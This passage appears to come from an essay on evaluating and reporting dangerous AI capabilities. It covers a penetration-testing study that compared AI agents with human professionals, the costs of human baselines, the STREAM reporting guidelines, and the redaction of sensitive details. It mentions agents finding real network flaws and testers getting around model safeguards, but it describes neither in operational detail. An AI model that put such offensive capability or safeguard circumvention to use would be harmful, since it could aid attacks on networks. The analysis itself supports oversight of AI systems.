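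A member of the research team also watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them. A criminal would skip that safeguard, but a university would want to keep it, and paying the observer even $18 an hour would double the cost of running the cheaper version.

The human hours are less certain than they look. Lin and colleagues asked professionals to commit at least ten hours, but their active typing time varied widely and didn't predict their success. The top-ranked professional had done substantial work on the network's public side before receiving the study's computer. The flat fee gave participants no financial reason to look for more flaws, so the human baseline may be too low.

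One of the study's strengths is that it scored human and AI reports by the same standard, with more points for serious flaws and for technically difficult ones. The mixed version also did well on this measure, scoring 95 against an average of 61 for the professionals. However, Lin and colleagues deliberately gave difficulty more weight than penetration testers normally would, so a client who only wants the easy flaws fixed might rank the participants differently.

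Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings each. A 95% interval for their average is about 4.3 to 9.5 findings, or $140 to $63 per finding at the salary rate. The mixed version's $66 falls inside that range. It also comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much it would vary between runs.

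The study is good evidence that agents in 2025 could find real flaws at a cost comparable to that of professionals, and today's models are much stronger. It doesn't establish a cost ratio, and certainly not one for attacks on a defended network, since the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. It also compares agents with people, so it doesn't measure how much an agent would help a professional.

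### Are rigorous baselines worth the cost?

Good baselines are expensive and slow to produce. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000. At that rate, a trial with 170 to 300 people in each group would cost $680,000 to $1.2 million in fees alone. The Los Alamos researchers estimate that a laboratory study takes weeks to months, and they conclude that nobody can run one for every new model. They also don't think a single study can serve as a lasting baseline, since even a change to a chatbot's interface could affect how much the chatbot helps.

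They propose running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to find out where AI helps people. Researchers could then build automated tests for those points and run them on every new model. This seems sensible, but tests built around one generation of models may miss ways the next one helps. Researchers would have to repeat the large trial from time to time to check that the automated scores still predict what people can do with AI.

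Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners are working towards shared libraries of standard tasks and infrastructure for tracking versions. Sharing would help most with the human baseline, the hours people need without AI. These hours change slowly, so several companies could use the same measurements for years if the task and the permitted tools stay the same. The hours needed with AI go out of date with each new model, but they are easy to measure again when an agent works alone.

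McCaslin and colleagues reply to the cost objection by distinguishing between reporting a test and running one. A company that already knows how many experts took a test and how long they had can report this in a few sentences. STREAM also accepts high cost as a reason for having no human baseline, and suggests that the company give a rough estimate of that cost.

The trial guidelines are less flexible. The paper acknowledges that some teams will struggle to meet all 33 requirements, but argues against a reduced version because the requirements depend on one another. It proposes templates, sample-size calculators and training to make compliance easier, and expects adoption to take about a decade, as it did for similar standards in other sciences. That is far too slow for the decisions companies are making about AI models now. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves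 studies. For now, a partial report that identifies its gaps seems much better than none.

The other objection is that a full report could help the people it is meant to guard against. An example question about a pathogen might teach a reader something dangerous, and a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards might show others how to do it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts of an example while leaving enough to show how hard it is. If a company can't publish some details at all, it can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. STREAM then treats the item as reported.

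This works only if the outside body sees enough to form its own opinion and is free to disagree in public. McCaslin and colleagues have reason to want more than a company's word. They cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for years. But hardly any of the information a reader needs to check a human baseline is dangerous to publish. A company can report how many people took part, what they were paid, how many hours they worked and how many failed without revealing anything about how to build a weapon.
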